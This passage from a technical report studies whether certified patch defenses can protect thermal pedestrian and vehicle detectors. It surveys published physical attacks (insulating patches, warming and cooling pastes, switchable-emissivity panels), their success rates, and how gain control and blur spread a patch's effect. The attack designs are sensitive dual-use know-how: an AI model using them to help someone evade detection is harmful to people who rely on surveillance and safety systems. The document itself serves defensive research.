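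An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the defense did best when it kept 45 of them. For eight altered pixels, the formula gives Δ ≈ 0.38, so the correct label must receive more than 88% of the votes. Keeping more pixels makes each answer more reliable but raises the chance that an altered pixel is among them. With 100 pixels kept, clean accuracy rose from 96.7% to 98.8%, but the median certificate fell from eight altered pixels to four.

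There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from 784, so counting the full vote is infeasible. Levine and Feizi instead classify 10,000 random selections and certify the result with 95% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong even when the attacker stays within the threat model. Sampling also lowers certified accuracy, because the defense must allow for error in the estimated vote. When Levine and Feizi later tried random sampling with columns on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 57.4% for the full count.

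At the best settings, randomized ablation could certify at least half of the test images against changes to 8 pixels on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. The true limits may be higher, since an attack on the defended MNIST classifier had to alter a median of 31 pixels to succeed. Certificates of this size would rarely cover a physical object and its side effects, because even 16 pixels are only 0.03% of an ImageNet photograph. This limits their use for sensors on which one device disturbs pixels in many places, even though the altered pixels needn't be adjacent.

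Randomized ablation is also inefficient against compact patches. Levine and Feizi compare the two methods on an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch. Four randomly scattered pixels include part of the patch with probability 0.46, while a 2-by-2 block does so with probability 0.25. On MNIST, randomly keeping 45 pixels would give Δ ≈ 0.78 for a 5-by-5 patch. The correct label would then need 128% of the vote, so no image could be certified.

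### Ablation compared with masking

The vote rule needs only an upper limit on the number of touched fragments, which can be anywhere in the image. Two patches touch at most 2T fragments, so a lead of more than 4T is enough. The defender can check this from the votes already counted, whereas PatchCleanser has to test every combination of four masks. But the required lead quickly becomes unrealistic. With 19-pixel columns and two 32-pixel patches, it is more than 200 of the 224 votes. The defender must also know the number and size of the patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises derandomized smoothing on this point, because artifacts in medical images can be irregular or spread over several regions.

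The certificate gives no protection against a disturbance of the whole image, such as a shift in a thermal camera's gain control, because it affects every fragment. Levine and Feizi tested the column defense on CIFAR-10 against an attack that changes every pixel slightly. The defense was less accurate than an undefended network, but not dramatically so.

Like MRCert, an ablation defense can certify an image that may already contain a patch. The winning class on the received image must lead by more than 2T. A patch can shorten the clean image's lead by at most 2T, so a clean lead of more than 4T guarantees that the image can still be certified after any allowed attack. Zhou and colleagues report that VOT gave this stronger guarantee for 30.5% of ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches and 12.1% with 32-pixel patches. MRCert did somewhat better at both sizes.

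In masking, the classifier must recognise the object with two masks on the image, but most of the image usually stays visible. Ablation requires it to recognise the object from individual fragments, and a 19-pixel column shows only 8.5% of an ImageNet photograph. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose accuracy if the useful evidence comes from a small region, because many fragments won't contain it.

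Suppose the only feature that identifies a vehicle is 20 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. As with a patch, at most 20 + 19 − 1 = 38 of the 19-pixel-wide columns contain any part of it. Even if all 38 voted correctly and every other column abstained, the lead would be 38 votes, far short of the more than 100 needed against a 32-pixel patch. Masking would also fail, because one of the masks would hide the feature completely.

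If the vehicle had three such features, one above another and too far apart for two masks to hide them all, masking could succeed. The columns would still provide only 38 useful votes, because the features share the same columns. Masking also works better if the classifier relies on how parts of the vehicle are arranged, since a narrow column rarely shows enough parts together.

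## How heating, cooling and insulating materials deceive infrared detectors

Researchers have altered thermal images with light bulbs, insulated clothing, warming and cooling pastes, and panels that switch their emissivity electrically. Most of these attacks are meant to make a detector miss a pedestrian, and several succeed more than 90% of the time in physical tests. Whether a patch certificate could cover an attack depends on the number and size of the separate areas it alters.

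### Why size, shape and position matter most

A printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera has almost no effect on a thermal one, because ink barely changes a surface's temperature or emissivity. Colour can still matter indirectly, since dark surfaces warm more in sunlight.

An opaque surface with emissivity ε radiates εσT⁴ per unit area and also reflects a share 1 − ε of the radiation from its surroundings. If the surroundings are at temperature Tₛ, the total power leaving each unit of area is

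εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴.

When a surface's temperature T is close to the temperature Tₛ of its surroundings, a camera that treats the surface as an ideal radiator reads about Tₛ + ε(T − Tₛ), where ε is the surface's emissivity. By this formula, clothing at 30 °C in a 20 °C room would read 29.5 °C with an emissivity of 0.95 and 26.3 °C with an emissivity of 0.63. Lowering the emissivity moves the reading towards room temperature but never past it, and has no effect if the clothing and the room are equally warm. Heating or cooling the surface avoids this limit because it changes T itself.

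Heating, cooling and insulating materials give an attacker few brightness levels to work with, whereas a printed patch can use a full range of colours. The insulating material in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) had almost the same grey value everywhere. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a warming paste and a cooling paste, which appeared at about 0.9 and 0.2 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). Thermal cameras also have relatively few pixels, so fine patterns blur.

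The material's grey level in the infrared image needs to contrast with the body's. In simulations in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), nearly black blocks hid 74% of pedestrians from the detector, while blocks with a grey level of 0.7, close to that of the pedestrians, hid 28%. *AdvDyn* found a similar pattern, with 82% success for black, 60% for white and 35% for a light grey close to the background.

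Because attackers have so little choice of brightness, they vary the shape and location of the material instead. Wei, Yu and Huang optimised both for each pedestrian and hid 93.6% of pedestrians in simulation. Optimising only the shape hid 59.7%, optimising only the location hid 54.2%, and optimising neither hid none.

They also measured how much keeping the pattern in one piece weakens the attack. When the optimisation could scatter altered pixels anywhere on the person, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, but the pattern looked like a QR code and would have been hard to make. Adding a term that rewarded clustering produced a compact patch and reduced success to 93.6%. This suggests that restricting the attack to one region does little to stop it.

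Patch certificates allow any pixel values inside the patch region, so they cover every pattern of hot and cold areas that fits there. They cover a wider range of brightness than necessary, but they depend on limits on the size and number of patches, and infrared attackers can vary both freely.

### Heat sources and insulation

The first physical attack on an infrared pedestrian detector, published in 2021, used a board of small light bulbs. A person holding the board evaded detection because the bulbs added bright spots to the thermal image, as Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi (2024) describe in *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid*. The compact board alters one region of the image. A later attack put flexible carbon-fibre heaters into clothing, which can spread the altered area over a whole garment.

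Insulation does the opposite, making the covered area look darker because it keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface. In 2022, researchers made clothing that wrapped the whole body in a pattern of aerogel, a very light insulating material. It deceived detectors from several directions.

Wei, Yu and Huang used the same kind of material but needed only a single irregular patch on the front of the body. They compared the three designs in simulation by average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The bulb pattern reduced the score from 100% to 35.9%, the clothing pattern to 12.3% and the single patch to 12.1%.

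They then tested the patch on a pedestrian, with about 200 video frames for each condition. Success was 94.7% from the front at 4 metres and fell as the camera moved to the side, to 92.0% at 10 degrees, 89.1% at 20 degrees and 83.4% at 30 degrees. It was 77.3% at 6 metres, 76.7% when the person sat down and 87.7% outdoors. From 3 to 6 metres, the patch did about as well as the full clothing.

The patch stops working once the camera can no longer see all of it. Wei, Yu and Huang estimate that covering every direction would take at least six patches around the body. A camera would see only some of these at once, and because a certificate applies to the image, it needs to account only for the patches visible together.

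The same method worked on vehicles. A detector for aerial images missed a patched vehicle in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%). Wei, Yu and Huang describe the patch as small relative to the vehicle. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) instead used a three-dimensional model of the car to design its stickers. A pattern designed for the whole car, like one on clothing, may put several altered areas in view at once.

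Other researchers have built patches that deceive visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. One design, which *AdvDyn* calls UCA, relies on the patch's outline because both cameras can record it. If the two images are aligned, such a patch covers the same region in both. To certify a system that combines the images, a defense would have to mask that region in both, because masking only one would leave the attack in the other.

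### Warming and cooling pastes

HOTCOLD Block attaches several small pieces to the body. Each piece is a three-by-three grid in which some cells may stay empty, and the attack jointly optimises the pieces' shapes and positions. The standard version has four pieces, each with sides up to 12% of the person's height.

Wei, Wang and colleagues varied the number and size of the pieces in simulation. With the side fixed at 12% of body height, one piece hid 8.4% of pedestrians, two hid 26.8%, four hid 40.4% and seven hid 66.8%. Seven pieces with sides of 16% hid 89.9%. The optimisation hardly mattered at this size, because seven non-overlapping pieces in random positions hid 88.4%.

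Their results also include three layouts whose outer squares have almost the same total area, although the filled area may differ because of the empty cells. One piece with a side of 16% of body height hid 14.7% of pedestrians, four pieces with sides of 8% hid 25.0%, and seven with sides of 6% hid 26.2%. Splitting the material seems to have made it considerably more effective, which gives an attacker a reason to use several patches and break the single-patch assumption.

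The pieces worked well on a real person at 1 to 2 metres but much less well farther away. Wei, Wang and colleagues attribute this to their camera, which had only 160 by 120 pixels and blurred the shapes. They also expect the attack to weaken from the side, where some pieces disappear from view.

Hu and colleagues replaced the grids with plain rectangular blocks that can point in any direction. Their standard version uses seven blocks. Each block's length is 12% of the width of the person's bounding box, the rectangle a detector draws around an object. They placed blocks on the front, side and back of the body and tested 28 combinations of distance and angle. The attack succeeded in every image at 3.8 metres, but at greater distances its success rate varied widely, with a low of 40.8% at 5.4 metres and 120 degrees.

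In simulation, optimising these blocks helped only slightly. Seven blocks placed at random hid 44.6% of pedestrians, compared with 49.2% for the optimised ones.

Hu and colleagues count twelve blocks in the physical version of HOTCOLD Block, whereas HOTCOLD Block itself reports four pieces. The counts probably differ because each piece consists of several pastes. The number of pastes does not matter for a certificate, because pastes that touch or lie close together can count as one region if a permitted square encloses them all.

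Some cooling patterns are long or repetitive. One attack uses two curved strips, and Tiliwalidi and colleagues list its success rate in physical tests as 67.2%. Like other long, thin patches, these strips would extend beyond masks designed for a square of the same area.

Tiliwalidi and colleagues use a grid of cold cells. In simulation, they applied one grid whose width was one fifth of the person's height. In the physical attack, they repeated the grid around the clothing so that a camera would capture part of the pattern from any side, which made the pattern less compact. They tested this version every 30 degrees around the person at six distances. It succeeded in every image in 34 of the 72 combinations of angle and distance, and its lowest success rate was 49.3%, at 11 metres.

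The attacks above fit a pattern to a particular person, pose or scene. *Thermal Topology Collapse* instead optimises one pattern over a whole collection of images for use on anyone. The pattern is a quarter as wide as the person is tall and consists of cold cells with curved edges inside a six-by-six grid. In simulations against the YOLOv3 detector, simple smooth curves hid 62.4% of pedestrians, compared with 52.2% for straight edges and about 40% to 47% for more complicated curves.

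A version of the universal pattern made with one image collection also hid 77.0% of pedestrians in another, MFNet, but only 34.3% in M3FD, which has more varied weather. In the physical test, the pattern always worked at distances up to 6 metres and worked 85.3% of the time at 8.4 metres.

A pattern that works without being fitted to each person makes an attack more practical, but a certificate still has to prove the same thing, because all the cells lie inside one square.

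### Surfaces that change their emissivity

Material with a fixed pattern may stand out against one background and blend into another. *AdvDyn* first measured this with static patches on the upper body. A general pattern succeeded 94.5% of the time indoors, 82.4% in front of vegetation and 52.8% in front of buildings. Patterns made for a particular background did better there but worse elsewhere. The vegetation pattern succeeded 91.2% of the time in front of vegetation and 31.0% in front of buildings, and the building pattern 80.4% in front of buildings and 68.6% in front of vegetation.

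The dynamic version is a panel of 24 cells, each of which can switch between two emissivities 0.32 apart without changing temperature. The cells differed by 2 to 3 °C in the thermal image. By the formula above, the panel was therefore about 6 to 9 °C warmer or cooler than its surroundings. If it were only 1 °C warmer or cooler, the same switch would change the reading by about a third of a degree.

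The panel was less effective than the static patches. In the field, its vegetation pattern succeeded 82.4% of the time and its building pattern 68.6%. In the city, the vegetation pattern succeeded 41.7% of the time and the building pattern 56.3%. Matching the pattern to the setting therefore raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but no result in its table for the switchable panel is that high.

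A panel with 24 two-state cells can show 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, patterns. This variety could be a serious problem for a defense trained on examples of earlier attacks, but it doesn't affect a patch certificate, because the panel covers the same area whichever pattern it shows.

In simulation, increasing the relative size of the patch from 0.18 to 0.28 raised the attack's success rate from 46.8% to 89.4%. A defender who assumes too small a patch would therefore exclude the more effective attacks.

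### Reading the success rates

The success rates below are the share of people whom the detector found without the attack but missed with it.

| Attack | Detector | Simulated success | Physical success | Physical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating patch (Wei, Yu and Huang) | YOLOv3 | 93.6% | 94.7% | Front view, 4 m |
| Pieces of paste (Wei, Wang and colleagues) | YOLOv5 | 40.4% | Over 90%, then about 34% | 1–2 m, then farther away |
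| Hot and cold blocks (Hu and colleagues) | YOLOv3 | 49.2% | 93.0% | Front view, 3.8–8.6 m |
| Cold grid (Tiliwalidi and colleagues) | YOLOv3 | 80.0% | 91.9% | All sides, 6–11 m |
| Universal cold patch (*Thermal Topology Collapse*) | YOLOv3 | 62.4% | 92.6% | 4.8–8.4 m |
| Static low-emissivity patch (*AdvDyn*) | YOLOv5 | 81.2% | 94.5% | Indoors, 2–8 m, up to 45° to either side |

The physical attacks often did better than the simulated ones, which is surprising because a real pattern has to survive movement, blur and errors in placement. The test conditions probably explain most of the difference. The simulations used a public collection of street images with many people and poses, while the physical tests used nearby, cooperative people. Many video frames of the same person are also weaker evidence than the same number of frames of different people.

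Attack success rates are hard to compare between papers. Wei, Yu and Huang's insulating patch hid 93.6% of pedestrians in their own simulation, but only 23.7% when *AdvDyn* tested it on another detector and limited every attack to the same area. *AdvDyn*'s physical tests also counted a person as detected at a confidence of at least 0.3, while *Thermal Topology Collapse* and Tiliwalidi and colleagues required 0.5. With a lower threshold, the attacker has to reduce the detector's confidence further.

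DETR, a transformer-based detector, was usually harder to fool than the older designs. Simulated attacks on it succeeded 4.5% of the time with pieces of paste, 6.1% with the cold grid and 20.2% with the universal patch. However, *AdvDyn*'s pattern succeeded 49.5% of the time, and the universal patch hid 72.2% of pedestrians from a related transformer detector on one dataset of night scenes.

### Do the attacks fit the size assumption?

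Most of these patterns cover a tiny part of the whole scene. In a thermal image of 640 by 512 pixels, on a person 120 pixels tall (the minimum height in several of the simulations), four pieces of paste with sides of 12% of body height cover at most 0.25% of the image, and the universal patch covers at most 0.27%. These figures and those in the rest of this section are calculated from the published dimensions, not experimental results.

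The square around the universal patch takes up more of the image as the person approaches. It would exceed the usual limit of 2% of the pixels once the person was about 324 pixels tall, or 63% of the image's height. A limit set as a share of the person's height would be more suitable than a fixed number of pixels.

The patterns take up a large share of the image when a classifier receives a close crop of the person. If the person fills the height of a 224-by-224 crop, the universal patch is 56 pixels wide, and a square of that width covers 6.3% of the crop. This is three times the usual 2%, but PatchCleanser's results for 64-pixel patches on photographs suggest that certifying a defense against a patch this large is at least possible in principle.

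Several separate pieces are a much greater problem. In the same crop, each of the four pieces of paste would be up to 27 pixels wide. To certify against four patches in arbitrary positions, PatchCleanser would have to check every combination of up to eight of its 36 basic masks, or about 41 million masked images for a single crop. PatchCleanser's undefended classifier took 17 milliseconds per photograph, and at that speed the check would take about eight days. Some of these combinations would also hide more than half of the crop. For the seven blocks of Hu and colleagues, the number of combinations rises to about 8.3 billion.

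Column voting would fail for a different reason. With columns 19 pixels wide, a 27-pixel piece can touch 45 of the 224 columns, so four pieces could alter up to 180 votes. The vote bound then requires a lead of more than 360 votes, but there are only 224.

The defender could instead use one region large enough to enclose all the pieces, but if the pieces can be anywhere on the body, that region may have to cover most of the person. A group of people causes a similar problem, because the scene contains several patches even if each person wears only one compact patch. *AdvDyn* tested only single targets and lists groups as a limitation.

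The table applies the size assumption to one person seen from one direction. The shares of the bounding box are based on an assumed height of 2.5 times its width, and they are upper limits because some cells may be empty.

| Attack | Altered area in one view | Does it fit a one-region certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | One hand-held board | Yes, if the permitted region encloses the board |
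| Heated clothing | Heated areas on a garment | Only if the region can enclose all the heated areas |
| Insulating clothing | A pattern over the whole body | No, because hiding it would hide the person |
| Insulating patch (Wei, Yu and Huang) | One irregular patch on a person or vehicle | Yes, if the region encloses its full outline |
| Pieces of paste (Wei, Wang and colleagues) | Four pieces, up to 14% of the box | No, unless the pieces are close together |
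| Hot and cold blocks (Hu and colleagues) | Seven blocks, up to 3% of the box | No, despite their small total area |
| Curved cold strips | Two long strips | No, unless the region is as wide as the strips are long |
| Cold grid (Tiliwalidi and colleagues) | A repeated pattern over the clothing | No, although a single grid would cover only 10% of the box |
| Universal cold patch (*Thermal Topology Collapse*) | One square area, up to 16% of the box | Yes, with a region one quarter of the person's height |
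| Switchable panel (*AdvDyn*) | One panel on the upper body | Yes, whatever pattern it shows |

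## Whether a heat pattern changes only its own pixels

An insulating patch or a switchable panel can change pixels outside the permitted region even if it fits inside that region. Heat spreads, the lens and detector blur edges, and the camera rescales the brightness of the whole picture. A defender can allow for most of the spreading and blur by adding a margin around the patch. Rescaling can change every pixel, so the margin would have to cover the whole image to contain it.

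### Heat flow and reflections

*AdvDyn* lists heat diffusion as a weakness of patterns made with bulbs, heating films or temperature-controlled materials, because heat spreads across their edges. Patterns made with materials that change only emissivity have sharper edges.

The distance that heat leaks depends strongly on the surface. Along a thin sheet heated at one edge, the excess temperature falls by a factor of about 2.7 over each distance

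L = √(kd/h),

where k is the sheet's thermal conductivity, d its thickness and h the rate at which it loses heat to its surroundings, per unit area and per degree. For a sheet 1 mm thick that loses 10 watts per square metre per degree, textbook conductivities give an L of about 2.4 mm for cotton, 7 cm for steel and 14 cm for aluminium. An excess of 30 °C would fall to 0.1 °C after 5.7 of these distances, or about 1.4 cm in cotton, 40 cm in steel and 80 cm in aluminium. These are calculations for an idealised sheet, not measurements.

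If a person 1.7 metres tall spans 120 pixels, each pixel covers 14 mm, so the leak through cotton adds about one pixel on each side of a heater. If a car 4.5 metres long spans 200 pixels, the leak through a steel panel adds about 18 pixels, and through aluminium about 36. A heater on clothing therefore comes close to satisfying the locality premise, while one on bare metal needs a much larger permitted region. Warm air rising from a heater can also warm the surfaces above it.

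Reflections are harder to contain within one region of the image. A smooth surface with an emissivity of 0.9 reflects about 10% of the heat radiation that reaches it, so the reflection of a heater 50 °C warmer than the surroundings appears roughly 5 °C too warm. The reflection may show up in a car window or on a wet road, well away from the heater, in which case the attack alters two regions.

### Blur from the lens, the detector and motion

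Thermal cameras blur small objects enough that the temperature displayed for an object depends on its size. *The size-of-source effect in thermography* (Budzier and Gerlach, 2021) attributes this to diffraction, scattering, reflections and aberrations in the optics, and to the division of the image into pixels.

Diffraction spreads a point of light into a small spot. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres and an f-number of 1.0, the central part of the spot has a radius of 1.22 × 10 × 1.0 ≈ 12 micrometres. FLIR ADAS, a collection of thermal street images used in many attack studies, was recorded with an f/1.0 lens. The camera's focal length and field of view imply pixels about 17 micrometres wide, so most of the blur from diffraction stays within one pixel of the heat pattern's edge. The manufacturer Optris gives a similar scale, saying that an object typically has to cover 3 by 3 pixels before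 a thermal camera can measure it reliably.

Motion can spread a heat pattern over more pixels. Most uncooled thermal cameras use microbolometers, tiny detectors that warm up when radiation reaches them and need time to cool. According to *Thermal Image Processing via Physics-Inspired Deep Networks* (2021), this produces motion blur with a tail that fades exponentially. *Pixel-Wise Motion Deblurring of Thermal Videos* (2020) reports a time constant of 11 milliseconds, measured by moving a cooler board back and forth in front of a warm surface.

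At the scale above, a person walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves about 100 pixels per second. Their trail fades by a factor of 2.7 every 1.1 pixels and falls to 1/256 of its original strength after about 6 pixels. A fast camera pan would lengthen the trail in proportion to the speed.

Margins of this size weaken the defense only slightly. Suppose the defender adds 3 pixels on each side of a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. The permitted region grows to 38 pixels, and PatchCleanser's masks grow from 64 to 69 pixels on a side, so each mask hides 9.5% of the image instead of 8.2%. In column voting with 19-pixel columns, the required lead rises from more than 100 votes to more than 112. But a 20-pixel margin for heated metal would require masks 97 pixels wide, each hiding 19% of the image.

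A margin doesn't fully restore the proof. Blur and conducted heat fade gradually, and even a change of a tenth of a grey level can move a pixel across a rounding boundary. Scattering inside the lens can also carry a little radiation far from a large hot object. Strictly, the defender needs a proof that also covers very small changes outside the margin, and masking and ablation don't provide one.

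### How one hot object changes the whole image

The simplest form of gain control stretches the range between the coldest and hottest readings over the available grey levels. For 256 levels, a reading T becomes

g = 255 × (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min).

A scene that ranges from 280 to 310 kelvin might contain a person at 305 kelvin against a background at 290 kelvin. If a heater at 340 kelvin comes into view, the range doubles from 30 to 60 kelvin and every temperature difference takes up half as many levels.

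| | Temperature | Grey level without heater | Grey level with heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 290 K | 85 | 43 |
| Person | 305 K | 213 | 106 |
| Difference | 15 K | 128 | 64 |

The heater has this effect wherever it is in the view, even if it covers only one pixel. The person's temperature hasn't changed, but their grey level has fallen by half. A mask that hides the heater in the finished image doesn't undo this, because the remaining pixels have already changed.

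*Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (Das, Matthies and Daftry, 2020) describes the same behaviour in practice. When hot objects enter the view, the camera darkens the image, sometimes dramatically from one frame to the next. The temperature readings of other objects stay the same, so the change arises only when the camera converts readings to grey levels.

*Basic AGC for Radiometric Lepton images*, a tutorial from the thermal camera manufacturer FLIR, gives a more extreme case. In a burning room, the walls are at 30 °C, a person at 37 °C and the fire at about 1,000 °C. With a simple linear stretch, the person and the walls would differ by only 0.7% of the range, or about two grey levels.

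A heater changes a minimum-to-maximum stretch only if it becomes the hottest object in view, so it has no effect on the stretch if a hotter exhaust pipe is also in view. Insulation and low-emissivity material usually appear at a temperature between that of the body and that of the surroundings, so they don't change the stretch's limits unless they cover the hottest or coldest part of the scene.

Simulated attacks generally omit the effect. *AdvDyn*, for example, pastes its pattern into a finished thermal image, so the pixels outside the pattern stay the same. Tests with a real camera include whatever gain control the camera applies, but the published success rates don't separate the effect of gain control from that of the pattern.

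### How real cameras limit the effect

Many cameras ignore the most extreme readings when they set the range. FLIR's *LWIR Video Camera Application Note* (2014) describes a linear method that typically maps the middle 90% of pixel readings to the grey scale and clips the rest to black or white. The share ignored at each end is adjustable, and for its more advanced methods FLIR recommends less than 1% so that the camera doesn't discard important content. In a 640 by 512 pixel image, 1% of the pixels would fill a square about 57 pixels wide, so if the camera ignores the hottest 1%, a heater that covers a smaller area can't set the upper limit by itself.

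A patch can still move the limit slightly. Suppose the upper limit is the reading that 5% of pixels exceed, and a heater covers 2% of the image. The heater accounts for two of those five percentage points, so the limit can rise as far as the 97th percentile of the clean image. Covering the hottest 2% of pixels with cold material could instead lower it to the 93rd percentile. These shifts are much smaller than in the minimum-to-maximum stretch, but they still change the pixels between the two limits.

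FLIR generally recommends a different method, plateau equalisation. *Plateau equalization algorithm for real-time display of high-quality infrared imagery* (Vickers, 1996) defines it as a generalisation of histogram equalisation. Classic histogram equalisation assigns grey levels according to how many pixels have each reading, so if the sky fills 60% of the image, it gets 60% of the levels. A patch that covers 2% of the pixels can shift the others by at most 2% of the scale, or about five levels, however hot the patch is.

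Plateau equalisation limits how many pixels count at each reading, so that a large uniform background doesn't use up most of the levels. It also limits the gain, so that the camera doesn't amplify noise in a low-contrast scene. However, the limit on the count can give a small patch more influence. Suppose the background fills 600 different readings, and the camera counts at most 150 pixels at each one, which is FLIR's default. It then counts 90,000 background pixels. A 2% patch in a 640-by-512 image contains about 6,550 pixels, and the camera counts them all if their readings are hotter than the background and varied enough. The hottest part of the background would fall from level 255 to about 238, a shift of 17 levels instead of the 5 it would shift without the limit on the count. This calculation ignores the camera's other settings.

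Some cameras also have a mode that assigns more levels to areas with large differences between neighbouring pixels. In this mode, a patch with strong internal contrast might leave fewer levels for the rest of the scene.

Gain control can also depend on earlier frames. FLIR's cameras can smooth changes in the mapping by combining each new value with the previous one. If a new frame contributes 16/256 of the result, about half of a hot object's influence remains 11 frames after the object leaves the view. An image can therefore differ from its clean version even when it contains no patch.

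These methods are common in systems where a thermal certificate would matter. *Scene-based algorithm for improved FLIR performance* (Gruben, Neiswander and colleagues, 2000) describes a military targeting pod that uses plateau equalisation and automatically adjusts its settings based on the scene. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reviewed nine public collections of infrared drone images and found frame-by-frame gain control in the vast majority.

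### Local enhancement, resizing and compression

Some cameras adjust contrast separately in different parts of the image. Lenhard and colleagues found this in two of the nine collections. FLIR's tutorial uses a common method of this kind, contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, which divides the image into tiles, equalises each one and blends the mappings of neighbouring tiles.

With an 8-by-8 grid, each tile in a 640-by-512 image measures 80 by 64 pixels. A patch inside one tile can affect an area of 160 by 128 pixels, or 6.3% of the image. If the patch lies where four tiles meet, the area grows to 240 by 192 pixels, or 14%. The affected area is bounded, but the defender would have to treat even a tiny patch as if it filled that whole area.

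Sharpening filters usually spread a patch's effect only a few pixels past its edge. But the sharpening mode that FLIR recommends sets its strength based on the whole scene, so a patch can change how strongly the camera sharpens the rest of the image.

Resizing an image spreads a change over neighbouring pixels, and enlarging it also widens any existing blur by the same factor. One collection in the review by Lenhard and colleagues stores images at a resolution of 720 pixels from a sensor 320 pixels wide, so a margin of one sensor pixel becomes more than two image pixels. The same happens when a defense enlarges a small crop of a distant person.

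Compression can spread changes further. JPEG encodes most images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so one altered pixel can affect its whole block. Video compression also predicts parts of the image from neighbouring areas and earlier frames, which makes it harder to bound the area that a changed pixel can affect. Lenhard and colleagues found compression artifacts in several collections.

### Using a fixed mapping

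The most direct remedy is to give the model readings that haven't passed through gain control. FLIR's *Can auto-exposure be turned on and off in Boson?* states that the Boson's output before gain control stays the same for a given temperature when hotter or colder objects enter the scene. The operator can also freeze the current mapping. Fixing the gain alone is not enough. FLIR's older cameras have a constant-gain mode that still shifts the average reading to the middle of the grey scale. If a heater raised 2% of the image by 50 kelvin, the average would rise by 1 kelvin. At 8.5 levels per kelvin, as in the example above, every pixel outside the heated area would become 8 or 9 levels darker.

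A fixed mapping has to cover all the temperatures the camera may encounter. If it covers 250 to 350 kelvin, the person and background in the example differ by 38 levels instead of 128. A fixed range of 280 to 310 kelvin keeps the 128-level difference and shows the heater as plain white, but on a hot day a vehicle at 325 kelvin would disappear against sunlit ground at 315 kelvin, because both would be white. Das and colleagues also object that choosing a fixed range requires knowing the environment in advance.

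*Thermal Chameleon* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured how the choice of mapping affects detectors on FLIR ADAS. The scores below are mean average precision in percent (higher is better).

| Mapping | Depends on the rest of the image? | RetinaNet | YOLOX | Sparse R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, full sensor range | No | 20.1 | 37.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed, three temperature waves | No | 29.1 | 53.3 | 41.6 |
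| Minimum to maximum | Yes | 22.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 |
| 1st to 99th percentile | Yes | 24.1 | 49.1 | 38.4 |
| Histogram equalisation | Yes | 23.4 | 40.7 | 39.1 |
| FLIR's gain control | Yes | 25.2 | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Thermal Chameleon network | Yes | 34.7 | 56.0 | 45.7 |

Scaling the full sensor range linearly lowered the scores considerably, especially for Sparse R-CNN. The temperature waves did much better. This method first converts each pixel's raw reading to a temperature T in degrees Celsius, using only that reading and the camera's calibration constants. It then calculates

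127.5 × sin(πT/D) + 127.5

for several values of D. A small D gives high contrast, up to 89 levels per degree for D = 4.5, but temperatures 9 degrees apart then receive the same grey level. Combining several values of D helps to distinguish them.

With three waves, two detectors scored about four points higher than with FLIR's gain control, and the third scored almost the same. Lee and colleagues also tested the detectors on a warmer Korean scene not used in training. YOLOX scored 46.8% with three waves and 46.5% with the minimum-to-maximum stretch, and RetinaNet scored 35.4% and 20.8%. A fixed mapping can therefore preserve locality without an obvious loss of accuracy, at least on clean images. Ten waves worked less well, lowering Sparse R-CNN's score on FLIR ADAS to 26.8%.

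The experiments don't measure what happens when an attacker suddenly changes the gain. They also include no masks, so they give no estimate of certified recall.

Readings taken before gain control still drift. *Uncooled Microbolometer Arrays for Ground Based Astronomy* (2019) describes a FLIR camera whose raw counts rise steadily until it recalibrates with an internal shutter, about every two and a half minutes. Drift makes a fixed mapping less accurate, but it doesn't break the locality premise if it would have occurred without the attack.

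### Masking before gain control

A defender who has the raw readings can also keep adaptive gain control and make it part of the model. The defense must mask the raw image first and calculate the mapping from the unmasked pixels alone.

If one mask covers all the raw pixels that a heater changed, gain control computes the same mapping from the visible pixels with or without the heater. PatchCleanser's proof then still applies, provided gain control is treated as the first step of the classifier. This conclusion follows from the proof, not from an experiment.

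The same reasoning applies to the Thermal Chameleon network, which had the highest scores in the table. How it combines its temperature waves depends on an average over the whole image, so a patch could affect every pixel of its output. This doesn't matter if the defense masks the raw image before running the network.

The calculation takes little compute, since the defense needs only one new mapping for each masked image. However, the classifier has to tolerate the resulting changes in contrast. If the clean scene contains an engine at 340 kelvin, a mask that hides the engine can double the contrast between a person and the background. The classifier must recognise the person at both levels of contrast, or the image won't get a certificate. Training on images with varied gain might help, much as training with blanked-out squares helped PatchCleanser.

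Ablation defenses can likewise calculate a separate mapping for each fragment, so that a heater affects only the fragments it touches. But a narrow column may show only a nearly uniform wall, and stretching its small differences would mostly amplify noise. A column that shows only part of a person's torso would also lose the contrast with the colder background. A fixed mapping probably suits these defenses better.

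Both remedies need the raw readings, which public image collections often lack. Lenhard and colleagues explain that users generally can't reverse gain control without knowing the range and mapping the camera applied, and most collections don't record these. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) says that automatic detection and recognition systems use the raw output, so deployed systems may be easier to certify than the benchmarks suggest. FLIR ADAS is a suitable dataset to start with, because Lee and colleagues used its raw 14-bit images. Wei and colleagues note that its camera ran in T-linear mode, in which the readings are proportional to temperature.

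## Whether a partly hidden thermal image still shows the object

A camera with a fixed mapping may keep a heat pattern's effect inside a small region, but a certificate also requires a model that can recognise the object with part of the image hidden. Good classifiers can often do this on photographs, because the object fills much of the frame and has several recognisable parts. But a distant person in a thermal image may be only 18 pixels wide, so a mask of the usual size can cover the whole person.

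### What a thermal image shows of a person

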